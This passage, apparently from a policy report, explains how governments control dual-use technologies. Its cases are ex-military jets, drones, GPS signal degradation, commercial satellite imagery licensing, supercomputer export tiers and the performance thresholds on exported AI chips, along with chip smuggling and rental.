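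The pilot needs an authorisation for the specific aircraft, and the FAA adds it to the pilot's certificate. Under the draft order, the crew of a jet with working ejection seats must also have trained on them within the past two years. The owner writes to the FAA with the purpose of the flights and the areas they will cover. An owner who wants to display the jet at air shows lists the coming year's shows by name and date.

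By default, experimental aircraft may fly only by day and in visual conditions, and must avoid densely populated areas and congested airways. Their pilots must tell air traffic controllers that the aircraft is experimental. In a letter about a military jet trainer, the FAA noted that the owner could carry passengers on practice flights and on flights to and from events, but never for hire.

Some of these limits are loosening. Since 24 July 2026 the FAA has been able to let certain experimental aircraft fly over densely populated areas in every phase of flight. Under the draft order, an operator who wanted this permission for a multi-engine jet would have to follow a structural inspection programme like the armed forces' own. Former military aircraft can now also fly for some new purposes, such as flying to a place where they will work for a government agency.

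The system works partly because a jet is hard to own in secret. It needs a runway, large amounts of fuel, scarce parts and qualified mechanics, any of which can alert officials to an illegal aircraft. The FAA checks a jet before its first civilian flight and can suspend its certificate afterwards. Some people want to copy the advance check for AI models. Pilots also have a strong reason to keep the aircraft safe because their own lives depend on it. These safeguards work better against accidents than against malice, since a pilot who planned to crash could pass every test and hold every certificate.

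### What airline safety says about licensing

Airline travel is much safer than private flying. The difference is evidence for airline regulation as a whole, but it doesn't show how much any one requirement contributes, including the 1,500 hours of flight experience. Airline passengers get more experienced pilots than a private pilot's friends do, but they also get a second pilot, a different kind of aircraft, professional maintenance and a company that supervises the flight. Pilots with 1,500 hours are also a selected group, because some of the less able or less committed give up long before then.

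The 2013 rule for first officers comes closer to an experiment, because it changed the requirements mainly for one of the two people in the cockpit. But it applied to the whole industry at once, so there was no comparison group, as with the machine-gun freeze. Airline crashes are also so rare that a modest improvement would take many years to detect.

A more useful lesson comes from the lowest tier, where the FAA started with small aircraft and few passengers so that it could learn from experience before it allowed more. It created the light-sport rules in 2004 and says it based its recent relaxation of them on 20 years of safety data. Those data don't prove that the new limits are right, but they are a better basis for changing limits than guesswork.

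### Drones, Remote ID and flights out of sight

Consumer drones lack most of the features that make a jet easy to regulate. They are cheap and numerous, they can take off from a back garden, and the operator stays on the ground, often out of view. Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, quoted in The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country*, says the FAA reports 837,513 registered drones, about four for every conventional aircraft.

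Since 2016, rules called Part 107 have governed commercial drone flights in the United States. The operator needs a remote pilot certificate, which doesn't require a flight test. According to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*, the operator must generally keep the drone in sight and below a set altitude, and needs permission to enter some controlled airspace. Flights over people or moving vehicles need separate approval. Much of the protection comes from the line-of-sight rule, because it keeps the drone close to the person responsible for it.

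Most drones must also broadcast identifying information, known as Remote ID, which an FAA spokesperson compared to a digital licence plate. Like a plate, it is useful only if someone reads it, and a person planning a crime can switch off the broadcast or build a drone that doesn't broadcast. Wallace says that pilots and air traffic controllers routinely report drones near airports. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wants operators who break the rules to face appropriate penalties.

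The line-of-sight limit also rules out much of what companies want to do, such as delivering parcels or inspecting long pipelines. Until now they have needed individual waivers, which are hard to get. The FAA has been testing alternatives in its BEYOND programme, whose first phase included more than 70,000 flights, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. In more than 48,000 of them, the drone flew out of its operator's sight.

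A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine. It would shift responsibility from the individual pilot to the company, which would have to run its own safety management and maintenance systems. This is closer to how the FAA supervises airlines. The rule should be easier to enforce, since a company has premises and records to inspect and a business to lose.

Congress told the FAA to propose the Part 108 rule by September 2024, but the agency did so only in August 2025. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the rule was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July.

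The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position. A crewed aircraft without it or a similar device would sometimes have to yield to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this rule in January 2026, and the GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. A small private plane that has been legal and visible enough for decades could lose its priority because a drone cannot detect it.

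The European Union also grades drone flights, in categories called open, specific and certified.

### Military-grade drones and drones in war

Manufacturers can remove the limits they build into drones. In 2025, the Chinese company DJI ended its built-in flight limits in the United States, which left operators with more of the responsibility for staying out of forbidden airspace.

American regulators have also begun to restrict drones by who makes them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most devices that use radio before anyone can sell them, and it keeps a "Covered List" of equipment and suppliers that it considers a threat to national security. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* describes rules, in effect since 13 October 2026, under which the FCC refuses to authorise a device containing digital components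 from a listed company if it would have refused the same device made by that company. Digital components here include parts that use timing signals of more than 9,000 pulses a second. This covers almost any modern chip, but not a plastic housing or a plain battery cell.

A separate FCC proposal, which received more than 3,800 comments, would ban the import and sale of foreign-made "military-grade" drones. The term would include drones that can fly in swarms, carry thermal cameras or lidar (which measures distance with lasers), or weigh over 55 pounds. These criteria are testable, but they also cover many drones with civilian uses. Rescue teams use thermal cameras to find missing people, and surveyors use lidar to map land. An American-made drone with the same equipment would fall outside the ban, so the proposal does more to limit foreign supply than to limit what a buyer can do.

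A drone can be useful in war without any of these features. In Ukraine, soldiers have used cheap commercial drones to find targets and have fitted them with explosives. Turning a fighter jet into a civilian aircraft requires specialist work to remove its weapons and an official inspection, but a consumer drone starts out as a civilian aircraft and its user can arm it later. Someone who does this in a war zone has no reason to get a remote pilot certificate.

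## Satellite navigation and imagery: one system with civil and military service

A satellite operator can change what its customers receive for as long as the satellite works, whereas a drone maker loses most of its control over a drone once it is sold. The US government built the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of navigation satellites, for its armed forces and also opened it to the public. For most of the 1990s, it used this control to make the civilian service less accurate than the military one.

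### Two signals from the same satellites

Every GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and uses the speed of radio waves, about 30 centimetres per billionth of a second, to calculate its distance from the satellite. With distances to four satellites, it can calculate its latitude, longitude and height, plus the error in its own cheap clock. Because the receiver sends nothing back, the operator doesn't know who is using the open signal and cannot cut off one user.

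GPS satellites send an open signal, whose format is public, and an encrypted one. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), users authorised to decrypt the military "Y-code" get the Precise Positioning Service, while everyone else gets the Standard Positioning Service. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, counts 31 working satellites that transmit both kinds of signal.

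Early tests showed that the open signal was much more accurate than its designers had expected. The Defense Department responded with Selective Availability (SA), a deliberate error that Lopez, writing in Flight International, described as "time-dithering". The satellites' clock signals varied slightly, and military receivers held keys that let them remove the error. A timing error of 100 billionths of a second shifts the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres. The operator could turn the error up, down or off from the ground without changing any receiver. Anthropic has similar central control when it serves one AI model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

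SA affected everyone without a key, including Americans. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US armed forces didn't have enough military receivers, so many soldiers carried civilian ones. The Pentagon temporarily switched the error off to help them.

President Clinton permanently ended Selective Availability (SA) on the night of 1 May 2000. The official *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* gives an even smaller horizontal error, 2.8 metres, in the first few hours, though this came from one type of receiver over a short period. Users didn't have to buy anything new to benefit.

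### How civilians removed the error

By then many civilians had found a way around SA called differential correction, which uses a second receiver at a fixed, precisely surveyed point.

1. The fixed station uses its known position, and the position that the satellite broadcasts, to calculate how far away the satellite should be. Suppose the answer is 20,200,000 metres.
2. It measures the distance from the satellite's signal, as any receiver would, and allows for the error in its own clock. Suppose it gets 20,200,060 metres. The signal is making the satellite seem 60 metres too far away.
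3. It broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres for that satellite, and does the same for every other satellite in view.
4. A ship nearby measures its own distances to the same satellites, applies the corrections and then calculates its position.

This worked because SA altered the satellite's clock signal, so every receiver that could see the satellite got the same error at the same moment. The station had to send new corrections every few seconds because the error kept changing. The method also removes much of the error that the atmosphere causes, since signals to the ship and to the station pass through similar air. A civilian with a correction service could therefore get a more accurate position than a soldier who relied on the encrypted signal alone.

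The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so it was paying to remove an error that another part of the government added. SA most affected users with no station nearby or no equipment to receive corrections, such as hikers and small-boat owners. A hostile army could correct the error by setting up its own station.

Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, gave other reasons for ending SA. He had promised in 1996 to end it by 2006, and his officials had concluded that ending it early would benefit transport safety, science and commerce. Threat assessments found that the change would have minimal effect on national security. The armed forces had also shown that they could deny GPS signals in one region during a crisis, which made it harder to justify degrading the signals permanently worldwide. In 2007 the government decided to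 buy GPS III, the next generation of satellites, without the SA feature. The official page *Selective Availability* explains that this made the end of SA permanent and removed a worry for civilian users.

Reviving Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, would achieve little now. Russia, China and the European Union run their own navigation satellites, and ordinary phones use several of these systems together. A phone that received a degraded GPS signal could rely on the others.

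### Speed limits in receivers and the newer military signal

The United States also restricted exports of receivers, because one that works at rocket speeds could help guide a missile. For many years its arms-export rules covered receivers designed to give a position above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more. Manufacturers complied by programming receivers to stop reporting a position when their height and speed were too great. Some makers cut off the output when the receiver passed either limit, although the rule covered only receivers that worked beyond both at once, so amateur balloonists have lost track of slow-moving balloons. The current dual-use rules set the threshold for airborne receivers at 600 metres per second, about 1,170 knots, and have no altitude limit.

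These limits make it harder to use a commercial receiver in a missile. They do much less to stop a government with competent engineers, who can read the public description of the signal and write receiver software without the limits. Once someone publishes such software, others can copy it.

The armed forces no longer rely on military GPS being much more accurate than civilian GPS. Their newer signal, M-code, is meant to resist jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing, which imitates it. M-code is also partly separated from civilian signals in the radio spectrum, so an army can jam civilian GPS in a battle zone with less disruption to its own reception. Jamming only that area leaves civilians elsewhere unaffected.

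M-code has taken a long time to reach soldiers. Breaking Defense (2026) dates the start of its development to 1999 and the first satellite able to broadcast it to 2005. The Pentagon had hoped to begin using it across the armed forces in 2009. The U.S. Space Force declared the signal operational for early use after a trial that began in June 2020. At that point 23 satellites carried it, but the main new family of receivers had not yet arrived. The operator could end SA in one night because existing receivers needed no change, whereas a better top tier required new equipment in every vehicle, weapon and soldier's pack that would use it.

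### Satellite images and the test of foreign availability

Private companies that photograph the Earth from orbit need a US licence if they are American or operate from the United States. NOAA, the weather and oceans agency within the Commerce Department, issues the licences. Until 2020 it attached permanent limits to them, often on image sharpness, and settled those limits privately with other agencies.

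Foreign competition weakened those limits. According to the preamble to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), no private systems existed when Congress passed the licensing law in 1992. In 2006 there were roughly 29 foreign systems, and by 2020 more than 250 others had started work or were planned. NOAA first proposed to divide American satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by technical criteria, but companies objected that nearly all commercial systems would count as high-risk. Under the final rule, NOAA instead classifies systems by who else, if anyone, offers substantially the same images.

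| Tier | Who else offers comparable images | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, usually a foreign supplier | The legal minimum |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | Must obey temporary orders to limit imaging or sales, and get consent before photographing other satellites in detail |
| 3 | Nobody | As for Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

The industry calls the temporary orders in Tiers 2 and 3 "shutter control". NOAA exempted Tier 1 because foreign satellites would go on taking the same pictures even if every American company obeyed. NOAA acknowledged that a Tier 1 system may still be dangerous, but argued that restricting the American supplier could not prevent the harm, so the government should instead protect itself, for example by hiding what it doesn't want photographed.

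Tier 3 gives the government time to do that. Its custom conditions last one year, with two possible one-year extensions. Any further extension requires a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State. In every tier, companies may not distribute images of Israel that are sharper than those the Commerce Department has listed as commercially available, so this limit also depends on what other suppliers sell.

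Deciding what counts as a comparable image takes judgement. The regulation, in the eCFR, defines "substantially the same" to mean a market substitute. Officials must consider sharpness, the wavelengths recorded and how often the satellite revisits a place, among other things. A foreign satellite that passes over a port once a week may not be a substitute for an American fleet that passes several times a day, even if its images are just as sharp. Free images can also count as competition, and NOAA gives the example of those the European Union's Copernicus programme publishes from its Sentinel satellites.

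### How a radar image moves down the tiers

Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud. Before the 2020 rule, American companies could not sell radar images with a resolution finer than 0.5 metres. Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail the radar can separate. Some foreign competitors were already selling images at 0.24 metres, so the limit cost American companies sales without keeping sharper images off the market. NOAA also pointed out that waiting for foreign rivals and then matching them would never put American companies ahead.

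Under the new rule, an American system that collects at 0.25 metres would probably start in Tier 1, provided the foreign images match it in other respects. If a company builds a system that collects at 0.16 metres and no one else in the world sells anything similar, the system starts in Tier 3, and the Pentagon can ask for custom conditions, such as a limit on sharpness. If a second American company begins to sell equivalent images, the Commerce Department can move the first system to Tier 2. The custom conditions then end, but the government can still order both companies to stop selling pictures of a war zone. Once a foreign company sells equivalent images, both systems can move to Tier 1 without any change to the satellites, and the government loses the power to stop those sales.

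In 2023 the American company Umbra released a radar image with a resolution of 16 centimetres, when it was selling images at 25 centimetres. Defense Daily reports that Umbra called it the sharpest commercial satellite image ever released. A change in Umbra's licence had just allowed it to sell sharper images. On 19 July 2023 the first set of Tier 3 licence conditions expired, and NOAA removed 39 of them, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. ExecutiveGov reports that companies could then photograph more than 99% of the Earth's surface and distribute the results, and that limits on one common type of radar ended.

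The Office of Space Commerce described the systems that benefited as "unmatched". Their restrictions ended because the three years had run out, although no rival had caught up. The rule is thus based on the assumption that foreign companies will eventually match a new capability, and it sets a deadline for the government to prepare, whether or not those companies have matched it by then.

### Satellite images during the Iran war

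The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested these assumptions. In March the American company Planet Labs delayed new images of the Gulf by four days, then extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran. Planet and its competitor Vantor told reporters that no government had ordered them to act, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April Planet began withholding images of the region indefinitely, which it attributed to a US government request to all imagery companies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Vantor said nobody had contacted it and that it was applying its own policy.

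The government can make requests of companies that it has no power to order under the licensing rule. Companies have a reason to comply, because the government is the industry's main customer. But outsiders can't easily tell how far a company is acting by choice, and a request doesn't have to go through the formal procedure for shutter control.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, stated that by November restrictions again covered wide areas, including Gaza, Lebanon and places where US forces are not officially stationed. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate imagery companies with government contracts.

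Officials reasonably fear that Iran could use the images to find and attack American troops. Even a short delay can help protect a unit that moves often, but it does little for a fixed base whose location is public. The restrictions also limit what the public can learn. Early in the war, satellite pictures showed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged, and showed that strikes had hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. A government may ask for such pictures to be withheld to protect its soldiers, its reputation or both.

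Customers who lost access looked elsewhere, and The National (2026) describes growing interest in European suppliers, which are not bound in the same way by American wartime restrictions. But European governments can cooperate with Washington. In July, at American request, the EU announced that it would delay its free images of the Gulf of Oman, then withdrew the decision two weeks later. The investigative group Bellingcat found that the EU had also been delaying images of Gaza City and the Israeli coast by more than 24 hours since March. The European Commission confirmed that it was restricting some images but would not say where (Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*).

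Chinese imagery is harder for Washington to limit. The Chinese company MizarVision published images of the war zone. A letter from the chairman of the House committee on China, quoted by To Vima, cited reports that the company may have used data from Europe's Airbus as well as from Chinese satellites. Kevin O'Connell, who headed the Office of Space Commerce when the 2020 rule came out, told the New York Times that China could easily get round the American limits by supplying pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

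## Supercomputers and AI chips: performance thresholds

A satellite moves down NOAA's tiers when a foreign company starts selling comparable images. American controls on computers have instead relied mostly on how much arithmetic a machine can do per second. In the 1990s officials kept raising the threshold as ordinary computers caught up with it. Since 2022 they have applied similar thresholds to the chips that train and run AI models, and have left the main one unchanged.

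### Four country tiers for supercomputers

Governments restricted supercomputers because they help with weapons design, including simulations of nuclear explosions. Restricting them was fairly simple while only a few existed and American firms made almost all of them. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). According to GAO's *Export Controls*, MTOPS indicates a computer's theoretical speed, not how fast it will solve a particular problem.

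In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted every country into one of four tiers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into force the following January. (The bureau later became BIS.)

| Tier | Examples | Fastest computer a company could ship without an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
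| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, most of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military and weapons buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Licences normally refused |

Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be on sale around the world within two years, and thought that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more had many strategic uses. They therefore let civilian buyers in Tier 3 have the computers they thought they could not withhold for long. Military buyers faced stricter rules, so a Chinese weapons laboratory needed a licence for some machines that a Chinese bank could import without one.

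The exporter had to work out what kind of buyer it had. The GAO found that computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, as companies took over checks the government had previously made. Some of those checks failed. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The institute returned it that November.

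Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object, and had to inspect the machine after delivery. China did not allow these inspections until 1998. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers no longer fast enough to need a licence.

### Why the MTOPS limits did not hold

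Ordinary processors improved so quickly that the government kept raising the limits. The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in February 2000, and in August the administration announced a rise to 28,000. The separate military limit ended that year. The general limit then rose to 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, 27 times the 1996 figure. The last increase reportedly came because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips reached about 190,000 MTOPS. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, several times the limit that had applied to a Russian weapons laboratory in 1996.

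Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster. For example, a laboratory could have bought ten machines of 1,900 MTOPS each without a licence, then used a network and suitable software to run a calculation that would otherwise have needed a much larger computer. Clusters work less well when the machines must constantly exchange results, so they did not replace supercomputers for every task. Still, a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking lower-end machines to get more computing power.

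In December 2000 the GAO published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. The GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all recommended dropping MTOPS. Shortly before he left office, Clinton supported ending the controls, but the law still required them.

The limits may have had some effect early on. In 1998 the GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors. The GAO criticized officials for raising the limits to match what was on sale without saying which military uses they wanted to prevent at each level. Improvements in desktop computers did not make those uses any safer. Speed was also a poor guide to danger. American engineers designed the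 F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS Cray, and simulating a nuclear explosion requires secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, approved a replacement measure called adjusted peak performance in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in 2006. The measure counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations need. It gives more weight to the vector processors typical of specialised supercomputers than to ordinary processors. It remains in use, and AMD (2026) publishes scores for its server processors. But it still describes a machine at the time of sale, and a buyer can add more machines later.

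### How to calculate total processing performance

The arithmetic in AI models is mostly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands of these multiplications at once, usually on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used for AI, and TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The main test, now called total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The legal formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. The 2 is there because a "Mac" is one multiplication followed by one addition, which counts as two operations. Manufacturers' advertised speeds usually include this doubling already.

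Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold of 4,800. The faster H100 has a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but multiplying by the bit length cancels out this gain. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

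The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but a slower link of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Chinese companies could buy both without a licence.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Dropping the link-speed test was enough to catch the A800 and H800, since both already had a TPP above 4,800, although officials said that the density threshold would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily.

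The density limit was more useful against splitting a chip into smaller ones, which nobody needed to try while the link-speed test existed. A maker could cut an H100 design into quarters and sell each as a separate chip with a TPP of about 3,960. Each would be under the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could reconnect them. But each quarter would have the same density as the full chip, about 19, which is above the strictest limit of 5.92. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), from the law firm Wiley, gives this kind of combination as a reason for the change.

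Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For a band of chips below those thresholds, the exporter must at least notify BIS before selling to China. This band starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of 1.6 or more, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia then released three more chips for China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) discusses these chips, which are close to the thresholds according to Nvidia's specifications.

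| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Density | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Just under TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Just under density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Just under TPP of 1,600 |

The thresholds also covered a gaming product. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) calculates a TPP of about 5,285 for the chip design behind the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best graphics card for gamers. Nvidia sold a slightly slower card in China instead.

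Designing to the limit is legal, and the rule still works in one sense, because the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. But neither TPP nor density measures how fast a chip reads from its memory, and the H20 reads faster than the H100, which helps when a trained model is generating long answers. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, although the chip was below every published threshold.

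### The AI Diffusion Rule's caps

By the end of 2024 officials were also worried about chips that went to other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and then made exceptions by country. Its three groups of countries resembled the tiers of 1996, but the 1996 limits applied to the speed of each machine, and a country could import any number of machines below the limit. The new rule dealt directly with clusters by capping the total processing power that most countries could receive, at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years.

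The rule let secure companies exceed the caps if they gained approval as data-centre operators, either for many countries or for a single one (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Small buyers needed no licence for up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule's control on model weights applied only to closed models, whose developers had not published the weights.

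Countries in the middle group objected strongly. The European Commission complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries, including some EU members, to "second-tier status". ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators the rule sent 120 nations a message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. Chipmakers warned that those countries might buy from China instead.

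The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The repeal removed the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted access to two specific models by letter.

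### H20 and H200 sales to China

The government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in mid-2025. In December Trump went further and said he would allow the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same TPP. The United States would take 25% of the sales revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second eligible for case-by-case licence review. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of 20,919. Regulators set these thresholds at levels that chips already on sale could meet, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under an existing threshold.

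The rule also caps shipments of a product to China at half of what the company has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The 25% charge is an import tariff, so the chips have to travel from Taiwan through the United States.

Beijing then restricted the sales too. By May 2026, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. But Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that they had pulled back after guidance from their government, which wanted to support Chinese chipmakers and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory. Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each, but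 in November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left as chief executive the week before.

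### Smuggled chips

Chips are small and valuable, and sellers easily lose track of them after a sale. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports, resellers' claims and similar evidence.

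Prosecutors have seen much less than that. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips with false paperwork. That is roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. The same week, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese buyers have the H200.

BIS has few ways to find a diverted chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls only work if someone can check who is using a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but they don't provide a way to do either. Inspectors in the 1990s had a similar problem with supercomputers, though these were larger and harder to hide.

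### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it by renting time on one in a foreign data centre, uploading its data and downloading a trained model. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the Diffusion Rule came out, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it serving Chinese companies, and that this was roughly as much capacity as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

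The law was unclear on renting chips. BIS's long-standing advice on cloud computing suggested that it was allowed. But in October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and did not state whether this covered a data centre that only rented the chips out.

BIS addressed renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that it knows provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries also count. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold to 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

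The supplier has to check its customer's customers. If a data centre refuses to say who its clients are and who owns them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't split a large cluster into small ones on paper. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

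The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products a user sees. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A Chinese company that can't rent a large cluster in Malaysia could therefore rent an identical one in Texas, unless another rule stopped it. This difference may exist because the government can monitor American operators more easily.

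To prevent smuggling as well as renting, the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a separate requirement. The list is shorter than the Diffusion Rule's, is based on the risk of diversion, and has no national caps.

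BIS also maintains that renting chips in this way to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023 if those companies were a data centre's main users. Companies that relied on its earlier advice are likely to dispute this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has the legal power to regulate the service at all, and notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it that authority.

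### The case for and against the chip controls

The US government's case begins with military use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and China wants them in order to surpass the American armed forces. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, also argued for protecting America's AI lead in his statement on the rental rule, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

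Limits on AI chips are more likely to stay effective than the MTOPS limits were. A few companies make the leading chips, and other products haven't reached the 4,800 threshold the way desktop computers reached the MTOPS limits. The threshold has also stayed fixed while Nvidia's chips have improved, so the controls became stricter over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best controlled chip reached 23.6 times the performance of the best uncontrolled one, and that the policy change on chips like the H200 could cut this to 3.54 times. Chinese companies have tried to smuggle and rent Nvidia's chips, which also suggests that they could not get enough equally good ones at home.

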